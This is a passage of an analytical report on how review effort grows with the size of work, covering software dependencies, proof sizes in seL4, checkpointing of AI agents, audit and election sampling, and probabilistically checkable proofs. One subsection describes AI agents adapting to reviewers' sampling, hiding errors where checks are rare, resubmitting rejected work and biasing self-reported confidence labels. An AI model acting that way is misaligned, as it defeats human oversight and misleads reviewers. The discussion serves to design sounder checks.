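In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2005) recorded dependencies between source files in a matrix, with a row and a column for every file and a mark wherever one file depends on another. They followed chains of marks to calculate the propagation cost, the average share of files that a change to one file could affect. Ten files in a chain have only nine direct dependencies, but their propagation cost is 55 per cent, counting each file as affecting itself. Removing the middle dependency leaves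 two chains of five and reduces it to 30 per cent.

The paper found that the Linux operating system had a more modular design than the first version of the Mozilla web browser. Mozilla's developers then redesigned the browser, and the new version was more modular than Linux. Two programs of the same length can therefore need very different amounts of rechecking, and a team can reduce the amount by changing the design. A redesign partway through a project would also distort an estimate of the growth exponent, because later reviews would cover a longer program with fewer dependencies.

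### Proof size in verified software

The largest dataset with a quadratic pattern comes from computer-assisted proofs that software is correct. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) analysed 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof. Many of the lemmas came from the verification of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Statement size was the number of distinct defined concepts needed to state a lemma, including the concepts behind those definitions. Proof size was the number of lines needed to prove the lemma, including any other lemmas it relied on. In all six projects, proof size grew roughly as the square of statement size.

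Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, explains that proving n properties of k lines of code takes about n × k lines of proof. In a microkernel, most features use data that other features can change, so the proof has to show that every feature preserves every invariant (a property that must always hold). Ten features and ten invariants need 100 arguments, while 100 of each need 10,000. If the number of invariants stayed at ten, the number of arguments would grow linearly with the number of features, and 100 features would need only 1,000.

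How well the quadratic curve fits depends on how researchers measure the statements. Its R², the share of variation it explains, ranged from 0.154 to 0.845 across the six projects. Some statements mentioned large definitions that their proofs never used. When Matichuk left these out, R² rose to between 0.73 and 0.937. But nobody knows which definitions a proof will use until it is finished, so this measure can't directly forecast the size of a new proof.

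*Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs* (Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues) extended the analysis to a public library of 215 proof projects. For about half of them, R² was below 0.5 or there were too few lemmas to fit a curve. Software verification projects tended to fit best, but even among the best fits, the coefficient of the squared term ranged from 0.07 to 21.29. A quadratic curve fitted to one project would therefore be nearly useless for predicting proof sizes in another.

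One of their curves also shows how a quadratic relation can look sublinear on small statements. For JinjaThreads, a formal model of a Java-like programming language, the fitted proof size for a statement of size x is

0.12x² + 16.48x + 283

The fitted proof size rises from 460 lines at 10 concepts to about 3,130 at 100, an average exponent of 0.83. If the curve holds up to 1,000 concepts, the proof would take about 136,800 lines, an average exponent of 1.64 over this second increase.

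Comparisons between whole systems are less reliable. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) gives figures for several, including three whose proofs people wrote largely by hand. SeKVM has a 1,700-line specification and a 24,000-line proof, while seL4 has a 4,900-line specification and a 165,000-line proof. If proof length grows as a power of specification length, these two systems give an exponent of 1.8. But CertiKOS has a specification of only 1,400 lines and a proof of 95,000, so comparing it with SeKVM gives a negative exponent.

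Proof size indicates how much effort a proof takes to write, but not how much it takes to review. Matichuk cites earlier work in which the effort of writing a proof, in person-weeks, grew linearly with its length. But once a computer has checked the proof, nobody has to read it to know that it is valid. A reviewer of seL4 would mainly need to read the 4,900 lines of specification and could skip the 165,000 lines of proof. At a constant reading rate, review time would grow linearly with the length of the specification.

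The reviewer must also judge whether the specification is strict enough. microkerneldude gives the example of a list-sorting program whose specification requires only that the output has the right length and is in increasing order. A program that ignored the input and returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy it.

Matichuk's multiplication still matters for reviews without a computer-checked proof. If a person has to confirm that every feature respects every requirement, and both grow with the task, the number of checks grows quadratically. The seL4 data supports quadratic growth for tightly connected software, but doesn't show how many minutes a human reviewer would need.

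### Checking an agent only at the end

There is some direct evidence that people spend longer on a check when it covers more unverified steps. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised a simulated AI agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps. Each person did each kind of task twice, once confirming the agent's work only at the end and once also confirming it at intermediate points chosen by a mathematical model.

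Intermediate checks cut the average confirmation time by 38 per cent, because people only had to consider the most recent steps. They cut the time for the whole task from 265 seconds to 229. Nearly all the benefit came from catching early errors. The checks saved about 29 per cent of the time when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late.

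Averaged over both conditions, people spent 54 of the total 247 seconds on review, which meant confirming results and looking for errors. The agent's work took up most of the rest.

The study's model can be used to calculate how the effort for each part of the process would grow on longer tasks. Each step succeeds with probability p, and an error invalidates every later step. The user first checks whether the current state is right. If it isn't, they inspect the steps since the last confirmed one until they find the first error, and tell the agent how to correct it. The agent redoes everything from that step onwards.

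Suppose the user checks only after the last of N steps. Step m fails an average of (1 − p)/p times before it succeeds, and each failure makes the agent redo N − m + 1 steps. Adding this up over every step gives the expected number of redone steps:

((1 − p)/p) × N(N + 1)/2

The agent's repeated work therefore grows quadratically. Diagnosis, the search for the first error, grows only linearly, because after each correction the user treats the earlier steps as verified and starts the next search where the last one ended. The user inspects at most N/p steps on average. The number of corrections also grows linearly and averages N(1 − p)/p.

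Zhou and colleagues assumed that each confirmation took a fixed time for a given kind of task. Under that assumption, total confirmation time also grows linearly. Their 38 per cent result suggests that the time per confirmation depends on how many steps are unchecked. If it is proportional to that number, the first confirmation covers N steps and each later one covers all the steps the agent has just redone. The total is then N plus the quadratic expression above.

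The table uses their success rate for image editing, 91 per cent per step, and extends the task from 12 steps to 120.

| Cost when the user checks only at the end | 12 steps | 120 steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 1.2 | 12 | 10-fold |
| Steps inspected during diagnosis (at most) | 13 | 132 | 10-fold |
| Unchecked steps covered by confirmations | 20 | 838 | 43-fold |
| Steps redone by the agent | 8 | 718 | 93-fold |

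Redoing work adds to elapsed time, but the user can do something else while the agent runs. Confirmation is the only part of the user's checking that could grow quadratically in this model, and the evidence for that is limited. The longest task had 16 steps, and part of each confirmation, such as comparing the final screen with the goal, probably takes the same time regardless of the task's length. If that fixed part is large, quadratic growth would be noticeable only on much longer tasks.

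The model also assumes that users find every error. In the researchers' preliminary study, eight people supervised real agents in 40 trials and failed to identify an error in five of them. In three of those, they knew the result was wrong but couldn't find where the agent had first gone wrong, because it had carried on and they expected it to correct itself. Checking only at the end could therefore take longer and give less assurance that the result is correct.

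Displaying an agent's actions in larger blocks, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, could speed up diagnosis. In their model, every state after the first error is wrong, so a user could find that error by checking the midpoint, deciding which half contains the error, and repeating. For 120 steps, this would take about seven checks. The method would fail on a report in which a correct paragraph can follow a wrong one.

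### Verified intermediate results

Checking at regular intervals removes the quadratic growth from this model. With a confirmation after every fourth step, the agent would redo an average of 30 steps in the 120-step task instead of 718, and confirmations would cover 150 steps in total instead of 838. The user would make 42 confirmations instead of 13, but the number of confirmations also grows linearly.

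The number of intermediate checks has to grow with the task, because a single extra check at the midpoint would roughly halve the agent's repeated work but leave it growing quadratically. microkerneldude makes the equivalent calculation for software proofs. If the effort of verifying a system grows as the square of the size S of its specification, splitting the system into k equal modules changes the effort from S² to k(S/k)², which is S²/k. Splitting every system into ten modules would reduce the effort to a tenth, but it would still grow quadratically. Modules of a fixed size would make the effort linear, because k would grow in proportion to S.

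That calculation leaves out the connections between modules. If designers can split the 200-step task, in which each step depends on 30 per cent of the earlier ones, into ten self-contained modules of 20 steps, reviewing the modules takes 770 minutes instead of 6,170. Comparing every pair of modules, at 20 minutes a pair, raises the total to 1,670 minutes. A 2,000-step task with 100 such modules would take 7,700 minutes for the modules and 99,000 for the pairs. Between these two task lengths, review time grows on average as the number of steps to the power of 1.8, nearly as high an exponent as before the split.

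Larger modules would reduce review time for the longer task. For a task of L steps with m steps in each module, rereading within modules takes about 0.15Lm minutes and comparing pairs takes about 10(L/m)². The sum is smallest when m grows as the cube root of L, and review time then grows as L^(4/3). For 2,000 steps, the best size is about 64 steps per module, which cuts the total from nearly 107,000 minutes to about 30,000. This assumes that comparing two modules takes 20 minutes regardless of their size, as it might if each had a short description of what it needs and provides.

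Some work is hard to split into parts. microkerneldude argues that dividing seL4 into modules probably wouldn't reduce the work of verifying it, because almost everything in the kernel connects to everything else. Even when a system can be split, the modules' specifications will usually be larger in total than the original specification, and someone has to prove that the modules work together.

### Explicit premises

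A reviewer can also save time if the work identifies which earlier steps each step depends on. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, tested this on solutions to mathematics problems. They define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but would not be enough if any were removed. An AI model first lists each step's premises, then checks the step's calculation in isolation and its logic against only those premises.

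A step can pass both checks and still depend on an earlier mistake. The researchers call this an accumulation error. Suppose step 2 wrongly gives a price of £12 instead of £10, and step 5 correctly doubles it to £24. Step 5's result is wrong only because of the mistake in step 2. A program can follow the links from each incorrect step to list the later steps that depend on it. After a correction, a reviewer then needs to recheck only those steps.

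Checking each step against its premises made AI models 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate at identifying errors. The study did not time human reviewers. The effect on review time depends on how many premises each step has. If each step has three, rereading them adds a constant amount of time per step, and total review time grows linearly. If each step rests on 30 per cent of the earlier ones, an accurate list of premises gets longer throughout the task, and review time still grows quadratically.

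The lists also contain mistakes. The best model for finding premises, Llama 3.1 70B, found about 97 per cent of them. If each step has three premises and the model misses them independently, the lists for about 17 steps in a 200-step solution would omit at least one premise, and the reviewer would have to search for the missing ones. Between 19 and 30 per cent of the premises the model listed were unnecessary. These add reading but don't change the exponent if their proportion stays the same.

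Finding the premises also takes quadratic work. Mukherjee and colleagues tried asking the model about every pair of steps, which takes 19,900 questions for a 200-step solution. They also tried asking only once per step, but each question included the whole solution up to that point, so the total amount of text still grows quadratically. With either method, a computer does the repeated reading, and the person can start from the finished list of premises.

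### Covering arrays

Comparing every pair can take little time when a single test covers many pairs at once. Suppose a program has 20 settings, each either on or off, and a fault appears only when two particular settings have a certain combination of values. The 190 pairs of settings have four combinations each, or 760 in total. Each run tests 190 of these combinations, one for each pair.

A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any group of settings of a chosen size, such as any pair. For three on/off settings, four tests are enough to cover every pair. One test has all three settings off, and each of the others turns on a different pair. For any two settings, the four tests include both off, both on, and each one on without the other.

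The same idea works for more settings. With eight tests, every setting is off in the first, and each is on in a different selection of four of the remaining seven. For any two settings, at least one test then has the first on and the second off, and at least one has the reverse. At least one test also has both on, because two selections of four with no test in common would need eight tests and only seven are available. There are 35 ways to choose four tests from seven, so eight tests can cover every pair among as many as 35 settings. With 11 tests and selections of six from ten, the limit is 210 settings.

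Eight tests are enough for 20 settings, and 11 are enough for 200. If a reviewer takes ten minutes to judge each result, review time rises from 80 minutes to 110, an average exponent of 0.14. If the time to judge each result grows in proportion to the number of settings, the exponent is 1.14.

Covering arrays are sets of tests designed to catch faults caused by a fixed number of interacting settings. The number of tests needed grows only as the logarithm of the total number of settings, but it is larger for faults that involve three settings than for faults that involve two, and a set designed for pairs can miss a fault that needs three. The method also requires something the reviewer can run repeatedly with different settings, which is not possible with an essay or a legal argument. In debates between AI systems, a related limit depends on fractional block sensitivity, which is roughly how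 many separate small changes could each reverse the answer.

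## Checking a sample instead of the whole

A reviewer with thousands of separate items to check, such as invoices, database entries or translated sentences, can read a random sample and judge the rest from it. If the work can tolerate a fixed percentage of errors, the number of items to read barely depends on the total, so the growth exponent falls almost to zero.

### How many items to read

Suppose a share p of the items contain an error. A randomly chosen item is correct with probability 1 − p, so n of them are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, that probability must be 0.05 or less, which requires a sample of at least

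n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

At an error rate of 5 per cent, the formula gives 58.4, so the reviewer needs 59 items. The reviewer needs 299 items at 1 per cent and 2,995 at 0.1 per cent. For small error rates, 3/p is close enough.

The total number of items doesn't appear in the formula. Each draw has the same chance of picking an error whether there are 100 errors in 10,000 items or 10,000 in a million. At two minutes an item, reviewing a sample of 299 takes about ten hours in both cases.

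If 1 per cent or more of the items in a piece of work contain errors, a sample of 299 items has at most a 5 per cent chance of showing none. A set of a million items could pass this check and still contain several thousand mistakes, which the sample does nothing to correct.

Rejecting work for a single error in the sample also means rejecting much good work. If the true error rate is 0.5 per cent, half the limit, a sample of 299 items will contain at least one error 78 per cent of the time. The reviewer can keep the same assurance and allow one error in 473 items, or two in 628. Even the 628-item rule rejects work with a 0.5 per cent error rate 61 per cent of the time, so distinguishing good work from slightly worse work takes a much larger sample than catching bad work.

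Rejections can bring back most of the growth that sampling removes. Suppose 5 per cent of an agent's submissions fail the 299-item test and a reviewer then reads each failed submission in full. At two minutes an item, the average review takes 27 hours for 10,000 items and 177 hours for 100,000, an exponent of 0.82. As submissions get longer, full readings take up nearly all of the reviewers' time.

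### When one error is too many

In some tasks, even one error is unacceptable. An agent that reorganises 10,000 files, for example, must not delete the only copy of an important contract. If exactly one of N items is wrong, a random sample of n items includes it with probability n/N, so a reviewer who wants a 95 per cent chance of finding it must read 95 per cent of the items.

| Items in the work | Sample to detect errors in 1% of items | Sample to detect a single error |
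|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 258 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 9,500 |
| 100,000 | 298 | 95,000 |

The numbers in the middle column are slightly below 299 because a reviewer who never reads the same item twice learns a little more from each one. With 100 items, the two columns are equal because a 1 per cent error rate means one error.

Tolerating a few errors reduces review time but doesn't change how it grows with the length of the work. If the work becomes unacceptable at D errors, a random sample of n of its N items misses all of them with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^D. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one error, the reviewer must read about 45 per cent of the items when D is 5, 26 per cent when D is 10 and 6 per cent when D is 50. These percentages stay the same as N increases, so review time grows linearly with the number of items.

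The number of errors tolerated, D, may grow with the number of items, N, but less than proportionally. If D grows as N^a, the sample needed grows as about N^(1−a) once the work is long. With a at 0.5, a project 100 times longer is allowed ten times as many errors, and the reviewer needs to read about ten times as many items. At a fixed level of assurance, the sample therefore grows more slowly than the work only if the tolerated number of errors grows with the work's length.

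### How financial auditors set the tolerance

Auditors look for material misstatements, which are errors large enough to influence someone relying on a company's accounts. They don't promise that the accounts are exactly right. The international auditing standard on materiality gives 5 per cent of pre-tax profit as an example of a threshold for a manufacturer. For each balance they sample, auditors usually set a lower limit, called the tolerable misstatement, because small errors in several balances can add up to a material one.

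In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor selects individual dollars instead of invoices. Suppose customers owe a company $10 million and the tolerable misstatement is $200,000, or 2 per cent. The formula gives a sample of 149 dollars. The auditor picks one about every $67,000 from a random starting point, then checks the invoice to which each dollar belongs. A $50,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be selected as a $500 one, and any invoice larger than the interval is certain to be selected. If a selected invoice should have been 40 per cent lower, the auditor counts that dollar as 40 per cent wrong.

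For a company ten times the size, the number of dollars the auditor must sample depends on the tolerance. If the tolerance also rises tenfold, to $2 million, the auditor still needs 149 dollars. If it stays at $200,000, the sample rises to 1,497 dollars, growing linearly with the balance. A firm might instead let the tolerance grow as the two-thirds power of the balance. The tolerance would then be about $928,000 and the sample would be 322 dollars, growing with the cube root of the balance.

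This method is poor at finding omissions. A debt that the company never recorded has no dollars to select, so auditors search for it elsewhere, for example in payments made after the end of the year. Similarly, a sample of paragraphs from an AI agent's report can't include a risk the agent left out, so the reviewer needs an independent list of what the report should cover.

### Factory lots and the square-root rule

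Manufacturers use published tables to decide how many items to inspect from each batch. In the standard tables, which grew out of American military purchasing, the normal sample is 80 items from a batch of 1,000 and 500 from a batch of 100,000. The sample grows about sixfold when the batch grows a hundredfold, so between these two points sample size scales as batch size raised to the power of 0.40.

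However, the tables provide more assurance for larger lots. If the buyer considers 1 per cent defective items acceptable, the rules allow two defects in the sample of 80 and ten in the sample of 500. A lot of 1,000 with nearly 8 per cent defective items has a 5 per cent chance of passing, while the lot of 100,000 has the same chance with only 3.4 per cent defective. The larger sample is better at separating good lots from bad ones, which makes sense because a wrong decision affects 100 times as many items. A buyer who wanted only the same protection for both lots could inspect 80 items from each.

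An older rule of thumb, common in inspections of farm produce and drug ingredients, is to check the square root of the number of containers, plus one. That means 11 out of 100, 101 out of 10,000 and 1,001 out of a million. As the lot grows, the number checked rises with an exponent close to 0.5, but the chance of finding a bad container varies greatly across these three lots. If 1 per cent of containers are bad, it rises from 11 per cent to 64 per cent to almost 100 per cent. If only one is bad, it falls from 11 per cent to 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

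The square-root rule gives roughly constant assurance only when the tolerated number of bad containers also grows as the square root of the lot size. For 95 per cent confidence in large lots, that number is about three times the square root, or 300 in a lot of 10,000 and 3,000 in a lot of a million. Few inspectors would deliberately choose that tolerance, so the rule is a convenient compromise with no general statistical justification.

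### Election audits and the margin of victory

In a risk-limiting audit, officials check randomly chosen paper ballots, with at most a set chance, say 5 per cent, of leaving a wrong election result in place. If the sample isn't strong enough evidence for the reported winner, they check more ballots and may end up counting them all by hand.

In one kind of election audit, officials compare each sampled ballot with the scanner's record of it. A misread ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, by moving a vote from one candidate to the other. If the reported winner leads by 2 per cent of the ballots but did not really win, the scanner must have misread at least 1 per cent of them. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of those errors, officials need to check 299 ballots, whether 100,000 people voted or ten million. They need to check 59 ballots for a 10 per cent margin and 2,995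 for a 0.2 per cent margin. In practice, they check somewhat more, so that a few harmless discrepancies don't lead to a full count.

Where scanners keep no record of individual ballots, officials must tally a sample of the ballots, as in an opinion poll, and the sample they need grows with the inverse square of the margin. When the reported result is right, a 5 per cent risk limit requires about 600 ballots on average at a 10 per cent margin and about 15,000 at a 2 per cent margin.

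The sample stays the same size as turnout grows only if the winner's margin stays the same as a percentage of the vote. If the winner leads by 1,000 votes regardless of turnout, comparing ballots with scanner records takes about 600 ballots when 100,000 people vote and 6,000 when a million do. The work again grows linearly with turnout, because the number of errors that could change the result stays the same.

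Some AI work has a margin for error. If an agent adds up 20,000 cost estimates and finds that one supplier is 10 per cent cheaper than another, a reviewer only needs to rule out errors large enough to reverse the ranking. Checking a few hundred estimates could be enough, provided no single one can be wrong by a huge amount. A mathematical proof has no such margin, since one false step can invalidate the conclusion.

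### How audit effort grows with client size

Financial audits provide some evidence on how total hours grow when reviewers rely heavily on samples. Dan Simunic's 1980 study of audit pricing divided each company's fee by the square root of its total assets. Poitras, Young and Talib (1995), in *What Determines Audit Fees?*, explain that Simunic expected fees to rise more slowly than size. He assumed the square root exponent rather than estimating it.

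Hours measure effort more directly than fees do. *The Production of Audit Services* (O'Keefe, Simunic and Stein, 1994) examined the hours that a large accounting firm spent on 249 clients in manufacturing, retail and technology. *An Exploratory Analysis of the Determinants of Audit Engagement Resource Allocations* (Bell, Knechel and Willingham, 1994) reanalysed the same data, leaving out work done abroad. The smallest tenth of clients had average assets of $1.3 million and took 257 hours each. The largest tenth had average assets of $1 billion and took 5,700 hours each. The largest clients therefore had about 760 times the assets of the smallest but took 22 times the hours, which means that hours grew, on average, as assets to the power of 0.47.

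In *Responsiveness of auditors to the audit risk standards*, Niemi, Knechel and colleagues studied 140 Finnish audits, 81 from 1996 and 59 from 2010, and measured client size by sales. The table gives the exponents from both studies' power-law regressions. The ranges for the Finnish audits come from models with different measures of client risk.

| Study | Measure of size | Measure of effort | Exponent |
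|---|---|---|---|
| Bell and colleagues | Assets | Total hours | 0.44 |
| Bell and colleagues | Assets | Partner hours | 0.45 |
| Bell and colleagues | Assets | Manager hours | 0.41 |
| Bell and colleagues | Assets | Senior hours | 0.36 |
| Bell and colleagues | Assets | Junior staff hours | 0.52 |
| Niemi and colleagues | Sales | Total hours | 0.42 to 0.49 |
| Niemi and colleagues | Sales | Partner and manager hours | 0.50 to 0.56 |
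| Niemi and colleagues | Sales | Fees | 0.48 to 0.54 |

The studies' results agree more closely than they should, because the studies control for different things. The Finnish regressions control for the number of subsidiaries each client has. Larger companies tend to have more subsidiaries, and each adds work, so without that control, hours would probably rise faster with sales.

The exponent may also rise with client size rather than stay constant. In the averages that Bell and colleagues report, it is 0.35 between clients with $1.3 million and $10 million in assets, 0.40 between $10 million and $100 million, and 0.63 between $100 million and $1 billion. A fixed setup time for each client would produce such a rise. For clients with less than $25 million in assets, a line of 264 hours plus 24 hours per million dollars of assets fitted slightly better than the power law.

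For larger clients, the slope was about 4.4 hours per million dollars. The two straight lines explained 83 per cent of the variation in hours, against 55 per cent for the power law. For a client with $4.2 billion in assets, the top of the sample, the power law predicts about 7,500 hours and the straight line more than 18,000. But two huge clients account for much of this difference. Without them, both approaches explained 69 per cent of the variation, and a model with a fixed number of hours plus a term in the square root of assets explained the most, at 76 per cent. It is therefore unclear from the data whether effort keeps growing less than proportionally to assets for the very largest clients.

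### Fees, assets and hours as stand-ins

Fees depend on both the amount of work and its price. In the American data, the average fee per hour rose from $60 for the smallest clients to $73 for the largest. Between those two groups, fees grew in proportion to client size raised to the power 0.50, and hours to the power 0.47. Gist adds that low introductory prices, fixed-fee contracts and competition weaken the link between fees and hours.

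Fees are also slow to change. Poitras and colleagues followed large companies in Singapore and Malaysia from 1986 to 1990 and found that the usual explanatory variables lost their statistical significance once the regression included the previous year's fee. They suggest that when the fee auditors would ideally charge changes, they adjust the actual fee by only part of that change. If so, when a company doubles in size in one year, the rise in its fee will understate the extra auditing it needs.

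Albrecht, Miller and Murphy (2022), in *Economies of Scale in the Audit Market*, note that fees reflect costs only to the extent that auditors pass savings on to clients. They also note that client size can affect fees through risk and complexity as well as effort. Large companies may have better internal controls, which reduce the risk of error, but they often have more complicated businesses.

Assets are also a doubtful measure of task length. One $50 million building may take less checking than 50,000 unpaid invoices of $1,000 each. When Bell and colleagues controlled for risk, complexity and the number of separate audit reports, an extra million dollars of assets at a large client added only 1.1 hours. At public companies with foreign operations, it added 4.7 hours. Much of the apparent effect of size therefore comes from other traits that large companies tend to have.

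Even an hour of audit work differs between small and large clients. Junior staff did 32 per cent of the work at the smallest clients and 55 per cent at the largest, while seniors moved from checking details to supervising. Total hours also include planning and reporting, and none of these studies measured the share of errors that auditors caught. An exponent of 0.44 could reflect efficient sampling, but it would also appear if auditors checked large clients less thoroughly.

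If the tolerance is proportional to assets, the sampling formula alone would give an exponent near zero. Real audit effort may grow faster because firms raise the tolerance more slowly than assets grow, or because larger clients have more subsidiaries and types of transactions that need their own samples. The hours data can't separate these explanations. They do show that total audit effort can grow far more slowly than the client over a wide range of sizes, even if the time needed to learn about a new client explains little of the gap.

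### Sampling an agent's work

An AI agent's errors often come in clusters, for instance when it misreads one instruction and applies it to 100 files. A random sample of individual steps is as likely to catch clustered errors as scattered ones, because every step has the same chance of being chosen. If 100 errors sit side by side in a 10,000-step log, 294 randomly chosen steps have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

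Sampling requires more reading when single steps make no sense by themselves and the reviewer has to read whole blocks. Suppose a log consists of 100 blocks of 100 steps each, and all the errors are in one block. For a 95% chance of finding an error, the reviewer needs to read 95 blocks, or 9,500 steps. In a log of a million steps with 100 bad blocks out of 10,000, 294 blocks are enough, but that is 29,400 steps. The sample size still levels off as logs grow, at up to 100 times the size needed when steps can be checked individually.

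Dependencies can also make each sampled step slow to check. If each step depends on 30 per cent of the earlier ones, checking a randomly chosen step means rereading an average of 15 per cent of the task. For 299 steps from a 10,000-step task, that is about 450,000 rereadings, compared with 15 million to check every step. Sampling reduces the exponent from about two only to one, because the rereading per sampled step still grows with the length of the task.

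A sample can also miss dependent errors. If an agent uses the wrong exchange rate in step 2 and 500 later calculations correctly apply the result, a reviewer who traces each sampled figure back to its source has 500 chances to notice the mistake. But if the reviewer only checks that each step follows from the previous one, the mistake is visible only in step 2, and the sample must cover 95 per cent of the steps to have a 95 per cent chance of including it. Computer scientists can encode a proof so that any error spreads across it and a few random readings will reveal it, but ordinary reports and programs don't have this property.

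A sample also supports conclusions only about the work it was drawn from. If a reviewer checks 299 of an agent's 50,000 invoice entries and finds no errors, that is little evidence about the contracts the agent will handle next week. A team that reuses the result for new kinds of work, or after a change of model, is assuming that the error rate is the same.

### Producers that adapt to the sample

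The calculations above assume that the errors are in place before the reviewer chooses what to read. But an agent might learn that reviewers always open the first ten pages, or every fiftieth entry, and take less care with the rest. This can happen without any intention to deceive. If developers train the agent on reviewers' verdicts, errors in places reviewers rarely check will go unpenalized and can become more common.

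Choosing the sample at random after the agent has submitted the work removes this advantage. The agent can no longer predict which items are safe to get wrong, so it can reduce the chance of discovery only by making fewer errors. Random sampling still gives little protection against an agent that needs only one malicious change, because a sample of 299 steps from 10,000 has a 97 per cent chance of missing it.

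Agents can also resubmit rejected work with little effort. Work with a 1 per cent error rate has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the 299-item test each time. If the agent makes only superficial changes and tries ten times, with a fresh sample each time, it has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once. To keep that chance below 5 per cent over ten attempts, the reviewer must limit the chance of passing to 0.5 per cent per attempt, which means checking 528 items each time. Limiting the number of attempts would require less checking.

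### Stratified and risk-weighted samples

A stratified sample divides the work into groups, such as the components of a program, and draws randomly from each. This ensures that the reviewer reads part of every component, whereas a simple random sample of 299 items can easily miss a small one. If the reviewer spreads the same 299 items across the groups in proportion to their size, the only extra step is sorting the work into groups.

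Guaranteeing the quality of every component takes a much larger sample. Detecting a 1 per cent error rate with 95 per cent probability in each of ten large components takes nearly 3,000 items, and the total grows with the number of components. If a project 100 times longer had ten times as many components, it would need ten times as much reading, so reading would grow with length to the power of 0.5. If the number of components rose in proportion to length, reading would grow linearly.

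Risk-weighted sampling means checking more of the steps where errors are likely or harmful. Suppose 500 steps in a 10,000-step task have a 5 per cent error rate, and the other 9,500 have a 0.2 per cent error rate. A reviewer who checked 299 steps chosen uniformly from the whole task would find 1.3 errors on average, while one who checked 299 of the riskier steps would find 15. But the second reviewer would learn nothing about the other 9,500 steps, which contain 19 of the 44 expected errors.

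Auditors have moved in this direction. Niemi and colleagues found that Finnish auditors spent 35 per cent fewer hours in 2010 than in 1996 on clients that audit partners did not consider unusually risky, after new standards put more weight on risk. Hours for high-risk clients did not rise significantly, although only four of the 2010 clients were high-risk. The study did not measure missed errors, so it can't show whether the shorter audits missed more of them.

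Someone also has to decide which steps are risky. If a person spends two seconds on each step, sorting takes 5.6 hours for 10,000 steps and 56 hours for 100,000, while reading the sample takes about ten hours in both cases. For long tasks, review time is therefore mostly sorting time and grows almost linearly with the number of steps. A program can do the sorting instead, but if the agent can influence the labels, for example by stating its own confidence, it can steer the reviewer away from its errors.

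Even accurate labels may reduce review time only by a constant factor. In *The Checking Problem*, the study of AI in regulated firms, citations and confidence statements reduced the share of output that needed human review to 49 per cent. If that share stayed the same for longer documents, review time would still grow in proportion to their length.

A reviewer can protect against wrong labels by reading every high-risk step and a random sample of the rest. In a 10,000-step task with 100 high-risk steps, the reviewer would read about 394 steps for a 1 per cent tolerance in the low-risk group. This total stays nearly constant as tasks get longer only if the number of high-risk steps does. If 1 per cent of steps are high-risk at every length, the reviewer of a million-step task must read 10,000 high-risk steps, and review time grows linearly with the number of steps where no error is acceptable.

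## Proofs and debates that let a checker read only a small part

When a single wrong step can ruin a piece of work, a random sample of its steps will usually miss the error. Complexity theorists get around this by having the prover, who supplies the argument, rewrite it so that one wrong step alters a large share of the text. The verifier, who checks it, can then catch the error by reading a few places at random. The amount the verifier reads grows roughly as the logarithm of the proof's length, and in some versions does not grow at all.

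### Making one error spread

The rewriting relies on polynomials. Suppose a prover wants to record the numbers 1, 4 and 9. The curve x² is the only one of the form ax² + bx + c that has these heights at x = 1, 2 and 3. The prover writes down the height of this curve at every x from 1 to 100 instead of the three numbers. If someone changes the third number from 9 to 10, the curve becomes x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)/2, which meets the old one only at x = 1 and x = 2. The two tables therefore differ in 98 of their 100 entries, so comparing them at one random position would reveal the change 98 per cent of the time.

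The same thing happens with longer lists. A polynomial of degree at most N − 1 can encode a list of N numbers, and two different polynomials of that degree agree in at most N − 1 places. If the table is 100 times as long as the list, changing one number in the list therefore changes more than 99 per cent of the table's entries.

*Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) shows how a verifier can detect errors in a proof without a correct table to compare it with. The prover writes out the history of a computation (for a mathematical proof, the computation that checks it line by line) and arranges it as a colouring of a fixed network, in which only certain pairs of colours may be neighbours. Any error in the computation produces a forbidden pair. The prover then encodes the colours as a polynomial and the rule about neighbours as equations, so that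 even one forbidden pair makes the encoded proof fail at a large share of the places the verifier might test.

For a proof of length N, the rewriting takes about N^(1+ε) steps, where ε can be any positive number, and the verifier's time grows as a power of log N. A smaller ε saves work for the prover but raises that power. If the power were 3, for example, the verifier would need about 8,000 operations for a proof of a million steps and 27,000 for a billion. Over that range, the verifier's time grows on average as N^0.18, and the exponent keeps falling as proofs get longer.

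The verifier can overlook a few changed symbols. But if a text has a noticeable chance of passing, the theorem is true, and a simple procedure can correct the text one symbol at a time.

Later work showed that the number of bits the verifier reads from the proof need not depend on the proof's length. The University of Washington's *Probablistically Checkable Proofs* credits this result, the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), to Arora, Lund, Motwani, Szegedy and Sudan. The verifier also needs random bits to choose where to look, and their number grows as the logarithm of the proof's length.

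Harsha and Sudan, in *Small PCPs with Low Query Complexity*, describe a version in which the verifier reads 16 bits. The verifier always accepts a correct proof and rejects any proof of a false statement with a probability close to one half. Twenty independent checks would read 320 bits and miss a false statement about once in a million attempts. However, the rewritten proof's length is slightly more than the cube of the original's, so a proof of a million bits would grow to more than a billion billion bits. With ε at 0.1, the 1991 method would need only about four million steps for the same proof, ignoring constant factors.

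In either version, someone still has to read the whole statement of the theorem. A verifier who read only a few places in it could accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem. Babai and colleagues therefore require the statement to be in an error-correcting code too, and encoding it requires reading all of it. They add that self-contained statements are long, because a theorem in topology, for example, would have to include the textbook definitions it relies on.

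The proof must also stay fixed once the verifier starts choosing which parts to read. Otherwise, a prover who answers questions one at a time could tailor each answer to the question.

### Questioning the prover

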